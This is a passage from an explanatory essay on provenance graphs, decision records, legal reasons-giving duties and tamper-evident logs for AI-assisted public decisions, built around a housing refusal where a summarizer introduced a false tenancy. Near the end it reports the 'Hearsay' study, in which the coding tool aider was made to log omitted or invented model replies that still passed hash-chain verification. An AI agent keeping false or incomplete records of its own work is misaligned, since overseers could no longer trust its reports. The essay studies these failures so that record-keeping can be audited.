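Few others appear to have taken up DecPROV. Its code was last changed in August 2019 and has three stars and no copies by other developers, according to its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *DecProv-O* (2017). In a follow-up, *Case Base Reasoning decision support using the DecPROV ontology for decision modelling*, Car aimed to advise farmers on irrigation by finding similar past decisions, but was still testing whether DecPROV could cover all or even many irrigation decisions. *Composable Trust Infrastructure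 for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a factory system with its own terms for a decision, the action that followed and the outcome of that action. Managers can use the system to find which decisions came before a fall in defect reports at a particular machine, but none of the three terms stands for a rejected option.

### Decision pipelines across organizations

DecPROV treats the fact that the applicant holds another tenancy as an input to the decision. Singh and colleagues would also trace where that fact came from. They call the whole chain, from a decision's inputs to its later effects, a "decision pipeline". In their illustration, sensor readings go into a predictive model, which writes its inferences to a data store. Another process queries the store and passes the result to a second model, which triggers an action. One system's decision becomes data for the next, and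 a different organization may run each part.

The pipeline for the housing refusal would start at the agency that keeps the tenancy register, pass through the case system, the model and the staff, and continue to any team that later relied on the refusal. It would also cover the supplier's design-time work on the summarizer, because Singh and colleagues include building a machine learning model and choosing its training data.

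They also want organizations to use provenance both while a system is running and in later investigations. For instance, software could filter out data past its expiry date, so that an expired register entry would never reach the housing office's model.

Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting the records. In disclosed capture, an application records what its developers programmed it to record, or lets users add details by hand. These records are relevant but omit whatever nobody anticipated. In observed capture, something outside the application, such as the operating system, records the data flows. This captures more, but the record is huge and unfocused, and it covers only the monitored environment. They expect most organizations to need both, plus manual entries for things that technology cannot observe, such as what employees were thinking. A later restatement, *Towards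 an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), adds business processes and workflow state to the list of things worth recording.

Singh and colleagues argue for the proposal but did not build a system to test it. They acknowledge that it needs organizations with competing incentives to keep consistent records, which may expose some of them to liability.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) illustrates how far an outsider can trace a system's decisions. The audit started from the timeline that users of the social network see and worked backwards through about 615,000 lines of code that the company published. It reached 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company did not release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For the component that attaches annotations by Grok, X's language model,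 the code shows which signals Grok returns but not how it produces them.

Bekavac and Mayer traced possible routes through code rather than the history of any particular post, so their result doesn't show what a proper provenance record would contain. It does show that the main decisions can remain inaccessible even when one company voluntarily discloses information. The housing applicant would have to go through at least three organizations.

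### Provenance templates

Neither DecPROV nor the pipeline idea ensures that each step records enough to be useful. Provenance templates are an attempt to fix this in advance. A template is a provenance graph with blanks in it. For the manager's approval, it might look like this:

```
activity(var:approving)
used(var:approving, var:recommendation, -)
wasAssociatedWith(var:approving, var:manager, var:policy)
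```

The names that begin with `var:` are the blanks. *Templates as a method for implementing data provenance in decision support systems* (Curcin, Fairweather and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the office's software sends a value for each blank when the step takes place. A server checks the values, fills in the template and adds the result to the stored graph. Every blank needs a value, so the server would reject an approval with no value for the policy.

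A template can also include a "graft" node, which marks where a new piece attaches to the existing graph, so that the recommendation in the approval is the same one that the editing step produced. A "zone" is a part of the template that can repeat in parallel or in series, with an optional minimum and maximum number of repetitions. Three rounds of editing would be a series zone, in which each round starts from the previous draft.

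Curcin and colleagues used two provenance templates in TRANSFoRm, a European project whose software suggests diagnoses to family doctors from a patient's symptoms. The software covers 78 conditions and runs inside the doctor's health record system. One template records the login, and the other records the symptoms, the medical evidence base, the rules that matched and the resulting recommendation. The login session links the two, so an auditor can trace a recommendation to the person who was logged in.

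The team wrote six audit questions and turned them into database queries. Some trace backwards, such as from a diagnosis to the symptoms that supported it. One traces forwards from a particular version of the evidence base to the patients who received a diagnosis based on it. If that version proves faulty, those are the patients to call back. The housing office would need the same kind of query for a faulty model.

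In the evaluation, 34 physicians held 408 consultations with actors playing patients in a simulated clinic. From this the team estimated that a London practice with eight doctors would fill in the repeating part of the diagnosis template about 1,000 times a day, which is a manageable amount of data. They did not measure whether the records were accurate or complete, but suggested comparing them with the same information collected by another method. They also left the question of whether doctors benefit from seeing the provenance to a later study.

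The diagnosis template ends with the software's recommendation and has no field for the doctor's own diagnosis, so the record cannot show whether the doctor took the advice. This is a serious omission for an office that wants to know what its staff did with a model's output. It comes from the template's design, so doctors could not have fixed it by being more careful.

Later systems use the same technique. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) fills templates with values that an application logs as it runs, and uses the result to explain credit decisions. *Non-repudiable provenance for clinical decision support systems* (Fairweather, Wittner and colleagues, 2020) applies templates to Consult, which helps stroke patients manage their treatment. Each template stands for one complete action, which makes it a convenient unit to sign digitally. Fairweather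 and colleagues also record how the template server built each record, so that someone can reconstruct the record later. Patients' answers to Consult's chatbot can't be predicted, so the chatbot submits the conversation piece by piece, as repetitions of a zone. They tested the system with simulated patients.

A required field can still contain a false value. If the case system always enters the current policy version, every approval will pass validation, including one by a manager who worked from last year's printout.

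### The housing refusal as a PROV graph

The graph below covers the refusal from the case file to the letter, using plain PROV. A complete file would also declare the prefixes. The first part lists the entities, activities and PROV agents:

```
entity(caseFile, [prov:type='prov:Collection'])
entity(registerExtract)
entity(medicalReport)
entity(policyV7, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
entity(summary)
entity(recommendation)
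entity(approvedVersion)
entity(letter)

activity(summarizing, 2026-05-12T09:14:00, 2026-05-12T09:15:00)
activity(editing, 2026-05-12T09:20:00, 2026-05-12T09:40:00)
activity(approving, 2026-05-12T10:58:00, 2026-05-12T11:02:00)
activity(sending, 2026-05-12T11:02:00, 2026-05-12T11:03:00)

agent(modelService, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', office:version="4.1"])
agent(caseworker, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
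agent(manager, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(housingOffice, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
```

The approved version may have the same words as the recommendation, but it also has the manager's sign-off, so it is a separate entity. The second part connects everything:

```
hadMember(caseFile, registerExtract)
hadMember(caseFile, medicalReport)

used(summarizing, caseFile, 2026-05-12T09:14:00)
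wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarizing, 2026-05-12T09:15:00)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, caseFile)
wasAssociatedWith(summarizing, modelService, -)

used(editing, summary, 2026-05-12T09:20:00)
wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, editing, 2026-05-12T09:40:00)
wasDerivedFrom(recommendation, summary)
wasAssociatedWith(editing, caseworker, -)

used(approving, recommendation, 2026-05-12T10:58:00)
wasGeneratedBy(approvedVersion, approving, 2026-05-12T11:02:00)
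wasDerivedFrom(approvedVersion, recommendation)
wasAssociatedWith(approving, manager, policyV7, [prov:role="approver"])

used(sending, approvedVersion, 2026-05-12T11:02:00)
wasGeneratedBy(letter, sending, 2026-05-12T11:03:00)
wasDerivedFrom(letter, approvedVersion)
wasAssociatedWith(sending, housingOffice, -)

actedOnBehalfOf(modelService, housingOffice, summarizing)
actedOnBehalfOf(caseworker, housingOffice, editing)
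actedOnBehalfOf(manager, housingOffice, approving)
```

The queries below are in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF data, and require the graph to be converted to PROV-O first. A plus sign means "follow this relation one or more times", and a slash means "then follow the next relation".

### Tracing the false sentence back

The obvious query starts at the letter and follows derivations:

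`SELECT ?source WHERE { :letter prov:wasDerivedFrom+ ?source }`

It returns the approved version, the recommendation, the summary and the case file, whose recorded members are the register extract and the medical report. This narrows the search, but the graph treats each document as a whole, so it can't show which of them contained the tenancy.

To trace the sentence, the office has to record the sentence. It could give the tenancy statement in each document its own identifier:

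```
wasDerivedFrom(tenancyInLetter, tenancyInApproved)
wasDerivedFrom(tenancyInApproved, tenancyInRecommendation)
wasDerivedFrom(tenancyInRecommendation, tenancyInSummary)
wasDerivedFrom(tenancyInSummary, registerExtract)
```

The same query, starting from `tenancyInLetter`, now ends at the register extract without reaching the medical report. Software could produce the first three lines by comparing texts, as long as the wording stays similar. For the fourth, the model service would have to report which document it used, and that report could be wrong. If the fourth line is missing, the trail stops at the summary, and someone would have to check the file to find out whether the model invented the tenancy or found it there without reporting the source.

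If the trail reaches the extract, the extract may show whether the register was out of date or the model misread it. Finding out why the register was out of date would require the other agency's records.

### Finding other decisions that used the summary

Suppose that a week later the city's hardship team, which makes one-off payments, opens the same summary and turns down the same person:

```
used(hardshipReview, summary, 2026-05-19T14:05:00)
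wasGeneratedBy(hardshipDecision, hardshipReview, 2026-05-19T14:40:00)
```

Nobody on the team recorded a derivation. A search for everything derived from the summary therefore finds the recommendation, the approved version and the letter, but misses the hardship decision. A looser query finds all four, because it follows what each activity used and then generated:

`SELECT ?item WHERE { ?item (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ :summary }`

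The looser query can also return decisions that the summary did not affect, because a summary can be used without influencing the decision. It is still the better choice for an office looking for victims of an error, since rechecking an unaffected refusal takes a few minutes, while missing an affected one could leave somebody without money.

Both queries work only if the hardship team's system uses the same identifier for the summary. If someone pasted the text into an email, the queries can't trace it past that point.

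If the model regularly misreads move-out dates, the office also needs to start from the model version rather than the summary. It needs to find every summary that version 4.1 produced, much as Curcin and colleagues looked for every patient whose diagnosis depended on one version of the evidence base. This requires a separate identifier for each version of the model. If the office keeps `modelService` as the identifier after an upgrade and adds a second version number to it, the graph no longer shows which version produced which summary.

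### Who acted for whom

This query is the easiest:

`SELECT ?who ?principal WHERE { ?who prov:actedOnBehalfOf ?principal }`

The query returns three pairs, showing that the model service, the caseworker and the manager each acted for the housing office. The original statements also name an activity, so the office can see that the caseworker acted for it when editing and the manager when approving. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV for related questions, such as which version of a model drafted part of an argument and which reviewer approved it.

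The graph includes only the relationships that somebody entered. It doesn't show whether the caseworker reports to the manager. It also omits the company that supplies the model, so an ombudsman who relied on the graph might never learn that the supplier exists.

### Whether the manager read the case file

The graph has an activity for the approval and an entity for the case file, so the question looks simple:

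`ASK { :approving prov:used :caseFile }`

The database returns "false", which again means only that the graph has no such statement. The manager could have read the file on paper, the day before, or in a system that doesn't send records to this one.

A slightly different query returns "true":

`ASK { :approving prov:used/(prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ :caseFile }`

This query searches for any path from the approval to the case file and finds one. The manager opened the recommendation, which came from an activity that used the summary, which came from an activity that used the file. A careless auditor could report that the approval "drew on" the case file, although only the language model is known to have opened it.

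Adding detail to the graph would help only partly. With a statement such as `used(approving, caseFile, 2026-05-12T10:59:00)`, the auditor would know that the manager opened the file three minutes before approving the refusal, but not which pages the manager looked at or whether the manager took anything in.

The office could make the negative answer more reliable by keeping a complete list, as in the rescue simulation, so that a missing entry is informative. The case system could store a list of every document the manager opened between 10:58 and 11:02, with a note that the list is complete for that system and period. If the case file is not on the list, the manager did not open it in that system during those four minutes. The manager could still have read a paper copy or seen the file the day before.

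The remaining option is to ask the manager whether they read the file. A template could require a statement that they had, but the graph would then contain only the manager's claim, and how much that claim proves depends on how people behave when a form asks them to confirm something. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) treats provenance as evidence that a decision record can cite, not as a record of the decision itself. Here the evidence is enough for an ombudsman to ask why the approval took four minutes, and the manager would have to answer.

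## What a decision record must contain

A PROV graph of the housing refusal could list every document staff opened and every text they wrote without showing why the office refused. The manager may have relied on the false tenancy, or may have thought the applicant's medical need too low and would have refused anyway. The data flows would be the same in both cases, so some researchers treat data flow as evidence about a decision and want a separate decision record. That record covers one decision and contains the outcome, who chose it, the material and rule they relied on, and the limits of the result.

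Courts have needed something similar for a long time, because they often have to review an official's decision without making it again themselves.

### Grounds given at the time

The English Court of Appeal case *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995) closely resembles the housing example. The applicant had moved from Greece and asked for emergency housing. According to the case summary *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, the council wrote to Greece for corroboration, got no reply and refused the application. It later said in an affidavit that its true reasons were not the ones in its refusal letter, and that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece. The court would not admit the affidavit and held that the applicant was entitled to have the decision quashed.

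By that standard, an office whose letter cites a false tenancy can't later defend the refusal by pointing to the medical report. A provenance graph could even make that defence more tempting, because it would correctly show that the medical report was in the file all along.

US courts apply the same rule to federal agencies. It goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize it. The SEC found no fraud, but made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest, citing principles that it said courts had established. The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principles. The SEC then defended its order by citing its long experience with reorganizations. That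 might have been a good reason, but the SEC hadn't acted on it. The Court held that it must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

Courts apply this rule to agencies, but not to lower courts or Congress. An appeal court can uphold a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason, and, as *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out, the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. Agencies are treated differently because, according to the 1943 judgment, Congress gave some choices to the agency alone, and a court that supplied its own reasons would be making those choices itself.

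In 2020, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, the US Supreme Court applied the rule to the 2017 decision to end DACA, a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The acting Homeland Security secretary had given only one reason for ending the program, that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after courts had found flaws in that explanation, a new secretary offered three reasons, two of them new. The Court did not consider the new ones. An agency may elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision with new reasons, but it may not add new reasons to an old decision.

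The government called this a useless formality, and Justice Kavanaugh argued that the rule should restrain only lawyers, not the agency's own officials. The majority replied that the problem was "the timing, not the speaker", and that late reasons force everyone to respond to a case that keeps changing. That seems right for the housing office too, because an applicant who has spent weeks proving that there is no other tenancy shouldn't then have to start on a new argument about medical need.

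The Court also faulted the department for not considering whether to keep the protection from deportation and withdraw only the work permits and other benefits. The government answered that there could be good reasons to keep the two together. The Court allowed that there might be, but said that a good reason to reject an option does not show that anyone considered it. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on a record of rejected options, which PROV handles badly.

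EU institutions have a general duty to state reasons. *Record Sufficiency* cites *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), in which the Court of Justice required the statement to disclose the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally. Missing or inadequate reasons are a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. Australian law is more specific, requiring officials who owe someone written reasons under an Act to list the important facts they found and identify the evidence behind them. A refusal letter written to that standard would have had to cite the register extract, which would have given the applicant a starting point.

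### How and why

Jennifer Cobbe, a Cambridge researcher on law and technology, distinguishes an explanation of how a public body made a decision from the reasons for it. For the housing refusal, the explanation is the path from summary to approval, and the reason is the rule about other tenancies. Cobbe also suggests that the law may need a way for the responsible official to show that they didn't simply adopt a machine's output.

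A decision record must show how the decision was made as well as the reasons for it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) explains that English law has no general duty to give reasons, and that judges mostly examine the process. Officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on information that is factually wrong, and can't hand the decision over entirely to someone else. To apply those tests to the housing refusal, a judge would need the reasons to know that the tenancy mattered, and the provenance to know where the tenancy information came from and whether the manager did more than sign.

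### What to record at each stage

Cobbe and colleagues build on this to propose "reviewability", in which an organization divides an automated decision process into stages and works out, for each stage, who may have to account for it, to whom, and what records that would require. The process starts well before any individual decision and continues after it.

| Stage | Steps | What the housing office might keep |
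|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why it wanted a summarizer, what risks it foresaw, its contract with the supplier |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The supplier's test results, especially on files with move-out dates |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff instructions, the model's input and output, the edits, the approval, the letter and what followed |
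| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, what the office changed, what it released and to whom |

A PROV graph of one refusal omits much of this. If the office bought the summarizer to halve the time staff spend on each file, that might explain a four-minute approval better than anything in the file.

The supplier would hold most of the model-building records, so Cobbe and colleagues want contracts that let the buyer audit the supplier or compel it to provide information. They mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party that claimed intellectual property in it.

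They also describe "unwitting opacity", in which people don't record something because it never occurs to them that it matters. They would keep only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to its likely readers, because recording everything takes up storage, endangers privacy and can overwhelm those readers. They insist that organizations record what staff actually do, since daily practice tends to differ from the manual.

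This framework for thinking about records is sensible, but it doesn't include a design for one. A housing office could follow it and still not know what the manager should write down at 11:02. Cobbe and colleagues say they don't prescribe how to build a reviewable system, and they leave record formats to future guidance. They also did not try the framework out in an organization.

### Earlier formats for reasons

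Planners and engineers have had formats for recording reasons since 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised issue-based information systems for planning and policy debates. Participants record an issue, the positions people take on it, and the arguments for and against each position. In the housing case, the issue would be whether to offer emergency housing. The tenancy would be an argument for refusing, and the medical report would be an argument for offering. Unlike in DecPROV, the rejected position has its own entry in the record, along with its arguments.

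Architecture decision records, which the programmer Michael Nygard described in 2011, are much lighter. A software team writes a short document for each important choice, giving the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. When the team changes its mind, it marks the old record as superseded and keeps it.

The Decision Model and Notation standard (DMN), from the industry consortium Object Management Group, is for writing down the rule itself. It is best known for tables in which each row pairs conditions with an outcome, such as "holds another tenancy: yes; outcome: refuse". Software can run such a table, and anyone can check a result against it. But the same table applies to all applicants, so it does not record this applicant's case, and it cannot detect whether a "yes" entered for them is false.

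*Record Sufficiency* observes that issue-based systems and architecture decision records have no place to state who had the authority to decide, how far the result extends, or how to challenge it. A software team hardly needs this information because it can reopen its own decision, but a housing applicant needs it because they can't reopen the decision on their application themselves.

In practice, design teams often stopped recording their reasons. One cause is that the people who do the writing are seldom the ones who benefit, a mismatch that Jonathan Grudin identified in 1988 as a common reason why software for groups fails. A designer stops work to record an argument that may help a maintenance programmer five years later. Another cause is that the records had to be structured. *Formality Considered Harmful* (Shipman and Marshall, 1999) argued that people avoid or work around systems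 that make them state structure explicitly. During a discussion, it may not be clear whether a remark is a new issue, a position or an argument, and stopping to classify it interrupts people's thinking.

Both causes would apply in the housing office, where a caseworker with a queue of applicants would be writing for an appeal panel that may never meet. Architecture decision records are probably less affected, because they are short, written in ordinary prose, and useful to the team that writes them.

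### Four uses and ten questions

*Record Sufficiency*, a November 2026 paper by Amadeus Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, is the most detailed attempt so far to say what the record of a single decision needs. It concerns claims that somebody has to settle because neither inspection nor mechanically applying an agreed rule gives the answer. A person, body or rule then assigns a status, such as "refused". Brandes worries that later readers take the status to mean more than it did. For instance, a hardship team might read "refused because of another tenancy" as proof that the applicant has somewhere to live.

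Brandes starts from four things a reader should be able to do with only the record and the items it cites: explain the status, bound it (see what one may rely on it for), re-derive it or see exactly why that is impossible, and challenge it. Ten questions follow from these uses. The housing answers are invented and assume that the applicant wrote on the form that they had nowhere to live.

| Question | Use | In the housing case |
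|---|---|---|
| 1. What was asserted, and by whom? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The caseworker: this applicant is not eligible |
| 2. Why was the claim not already settled? | Explain, bound | The form and the summary disagree about a tenancy |
| 3. On what material was it decided? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The summary and the register extract |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The manager |
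| 5. Under which rule, applied how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Policy version 7, which excludes anyone with another tenancy |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Refused, for this application only |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | That the applicant lied, or should get no other help |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The tenancy exists and version 7 is in force |
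| 9. Can someone re-derive it, and what can't they repeat? | Re-derive | Yes, except for the caseworker's judgment of which source to believe |
| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge | The review panel, with proof that the tenancy has ended |

For each question, Brandes imagines a record that answers only the other nine and asks which use fails. If the record doesn't answer question 10, for example, the applicant may understand the refusal perfectly but not know where to appeal. PROV can help with questions 3 and 4, and partly with 5 if the record names a plan, but has no standard terms for most of the others. Brandes doesn't claim the list is the only possible one. Brandes also wrote the questions with an existing data format in mind, Brandes's own Disposition Record Kernel, so the good fit between the two doesn't validate either one.

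Brandes also uses Question 2 to decide whether a decision record is necessary at all. If nothing was unsettled, an event log is enough. This use of the question looks weak because it depends on the caseworker noticing a problem. A caseworker who doesn't notice that the form and the summary disagree sees a clear rule and a clear fact, and would keep only a log even though the fact was wrong. An office would be safer writing a record for every refusal.

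The record must also be accurate. Brandes wants the deciding authority to write it when it issues the decision, because a reader can't tell an accurate record written afterwards from a rationalization. Courts distrust late explanations for the same reason.

### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

Brandes distinguishes four easily confused properties. *Conformance* means that the required parts are present, the fields are filled in, and the parts don't contradict one another. General-purpose software can check this. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough for the four uses, which only a reader can judge. For example, "Contact the relevant team" would conform as an answer to question 10 but would be useless to the applicant.

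A record has *fidelity* if it describes the decision truthfully. For example, a record that lists the register extract as material has fidelity only if the manager relied on that extract. Checking the record alone cannot establish this. *Merits* concern whether the decision was right.

A record is sufficient, in Brandes's sense, if it has adequacy and fidelity, even if the decision is wrong. For example, if the office truthfully records that it refused because the register showed a tenancy, the record can be sufficient even though there was no tenancy. The applicant can then use questions 3 and 8 to identify what to challenge. The Court of Justice makes the same distinction between adequate reasons and a lawful decision.

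### The test on altered records

To test how many defects software can catch, Brandes wrote three synthetic records, about a dataset label, an advertising image and a change to a clinical trial's registration. A script then made 164 altered copies, each with one defect. The Disposition Record Kernel comes with only one check, schema validation, which rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. In those, the script had emptied a field (60 copies), deleted a field required for the record's subject (23), or broken a relation between fields (30), for instance by making a rule cite evidence that the record didn't list.

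The schema caught 51 of the 164 defects, and three further checks caught the rest. Brandes acknowledges designing both the checks and the defects, so the three checks were almost certain to succeed. The schema's share depends on how many defects of each type Brandes chose to make, so it doesn't indicate what share the schema would catch in real records.

In one record from the same study, all 19 fields that answer the ten questions are empty, and the schema still accepts it. The five example records that Brandes had earlier published with the format pass all four checks, but they came from a template. As a result, the record of a dispute about a label and the record of a decision to admit a piece of software give the same vague way to challenge the outcome. Busy caseworkers will probably use boilerplate too, since even the format's designer did.

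Brandes also constructed two records to defeat the checks. The first reports a split vote between annotators as unanimous. It passes every check, and a reader would find it adequate. The second accurately describes a system that applied its rule wrongly. It also passes, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed evidence gets a different answer and can find in the record where to object.

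### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

Brandes also evaluated a format designed by somebody else, the one used for statements of reasons under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires hosting services to give users such a statement when they restrict content or accounts, and online platforms must also send their statements to a public database. Brandes graded the 35 attributes in the database's schema against the ten questions, and then graded 25 real statements, each from a different platform.

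| Question | What the schema can hold | Real statements: full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | Partial | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| 2. Why unsettled | None | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 3. Material | Full | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| 4. Who decided | Full | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Rule and its application | Full | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| 6. Status and scope | Full | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. What it does not establish | Partial | 0 | 5 | 20 |
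| 8. What must stay true | None | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 9. Re-derivation | None | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 10. Route of challenge | None | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The schema covers four questions in full, two in part and four not at all. The zero for question 10 is less serious than it looks, because the law requires redress information in the statement sent to the user, and only the public copy omits it. Brandes did not examine the statements users received.

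The schema has a field for question 5, why the content breaks the rule, and Brandes had expected most platforms to answer it properly. But in 18 of the 25 statements, the platform didn't explain in free text why the item fell under the rule. In 15 of those 18, it only repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another explained that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would go through.

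These numbers are uncertain. A language model did the grading and Brandes checked it, but no independent person repeated it. Partway through reading the statements, Brandes adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a specific reason, which cuts the number of statements that fully answer question 5 from seven to one. Brandes also corrected three of the schema grades, one of them after the statements were graded. Twenty-three of the statements come from a single day, and the database holds more than 4.7 billion. A second person grading the same material would probably find the same broad pattern, since the zeros and near-zeros are hard to dispute, but might not reach the same counts of seven.

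Nobody has yet tested whether readers do better with a record that answers the ten questions. Brandes ran no user study and does not claim that organizations would adopt the format or that it satisfies any law.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

Four articles of the AI Act bear directly on decision records. All four concern "high-risk" systems, including many of those in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as employment, education and access to essential services.

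| Article | Duty | Date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The organization using the system monitors it, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
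| 86 | On request, that organization explains the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 |

The first three dates were all 2 August 2026 until the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed them on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendments do not change the wording of the four articles.

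As of December 2026, the housing office has no duty under the act to keep logs, and it may not have one for years. A high-risk system in service before December 2027 comes under the act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The supplier might also argue that a summarizer isn't high-risk, since the act exempts some Annex III systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but it would have to document that argument.

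It is unclear whether the applicant could use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The right has applied since August, because the *Digital Omnibus* postponed the chapter on high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the article that makes those systems high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that access to essential services is among the fields with the later date.

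Even once all its provisions apply, the act won't require a decision record. Article 12 covers events in the AI system that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. An office could comply by logging the summarizer's runs, without recording what the caseworker changed or why the manager agreed, and that log might be gone after six months. If the applicant then asked for an explanation under Article 86, someone would have to reconstruct the main elements of the decision from memory, which can produce an after-the-fact rationalization.

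### Access to the logic of automated decisions

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is solely automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. An office with a caseworker and a manager would say its decisions aren't solely automated.

That defence is weaker than it used to be. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case about a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether the same reasoning covers a written summary is an open question, but a manager who approves a recommendation in four minutes may well be drawing on the summary as strongly as a lender draws on a score.

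In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that shows which personal data were used and how they affected the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

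A less well-known part of Article 15 may be more useful for tracing the false tenancy. When an organization got personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, that person can ask for "any available information as to their source", whether or not the decision was automated. The housing applicant could therefore ask today where the tenancy came from. But the right covers only available information, so an office that never recorded which document the summary relied on would have little to send.

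## Whether a record is complete, unaltered and true

Even if the housing office sends the applicant what appears to be a full record of the refusal, the applicant has reason to doubt it, because the office wrote it. Someone may have changed the record after the complaint, left something out, or written something false on the day of the refusal.

| Property | Failure in the housing case | Safeguard |
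|---|---|---|
| Integrity: nobody has altered the stored record | Someone rewrites the caseworker's entry after the complaint | A hash chain, with a fingerprint held outside the office |
| Completeness: nothing that belongs in the record is missing | The caseworker edits the recommendation a second time and the system doesn't log it | A second record of the same actions, kept by someone else |
| Fidelity: what the record says about the decision is true | The approval entry says the manager read the case file, but the manager didn't | Evidence from a source that observed the event itself |

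Integrity is by far the easiest to protect, and most of the available technology does only that.

### A hash chain with three records

A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length string that works as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

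Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a small logging library around a common hash function, SHA-256. It calculates each record's fingerprint from the record's content and the fingerprint of the record before:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*record*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

The first record has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Here is a chain for the housing refusal, with invented fingerprints of four characters (real ones have 64):

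| | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:15, model version 4.1 produced the summary | GENESIS | `7c1e` |
| 2 | 09:40, caseworker saved the recommendation | `7c1e` | `b940` |
| 3 | 11:02, manager read the case file and approved | `b940` | `2fa6` |

An auditor's program checks the log by recalculating every fingerprint from the top. Suppose that after the complaint somebody adds "after checking the register" to record 2. The program calculates `51d3` for that record, finds `b940` in the log and reports a mismatch. If the forger also replaces the stored `b940` with `51d3`, the mismatch moves to record 3, which still contains `b940` as the previous fingerprint.

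But the forger can also recalculate record 3, and then the whole chain verifies. Deleting records from the end is even easier. If somebody deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still verify, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. An office that controls its entire log can rewrite it without detection unless someone outside the office has a copy of the last fingerprint, `2fa6`.

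Even an outside copy can't reveal an event that the office never recorded or a record that was false from the start. If the caseworker edited the recommendation again at 10:15 and the system didn't log it, the office built the chain without that edit, and its three records still verify. If the manager never opened the case file, record 3 is false, but it verifies just as a true record would.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a hash chain can verify even when the record was incomplete or false when it was written. They added a chain to the record kept by aider, a program that lets a language model edit code, and made aider write the record falsely. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

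### Timestamps and public logs

An office can send a fingerprint to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the service signs `2fa6` at 11:05 on 12 May, the office can later prove that all three records existed by then. This would be useful in a court that accepts only the grounds given when the decision was made. The timestamp proves that somebody had written by 11:05 that the manager approved the refusal at 11:02, but not that the manager did so. An office that gets a timestamp only once a day, in the evening, could also rewrite that day's records until then.

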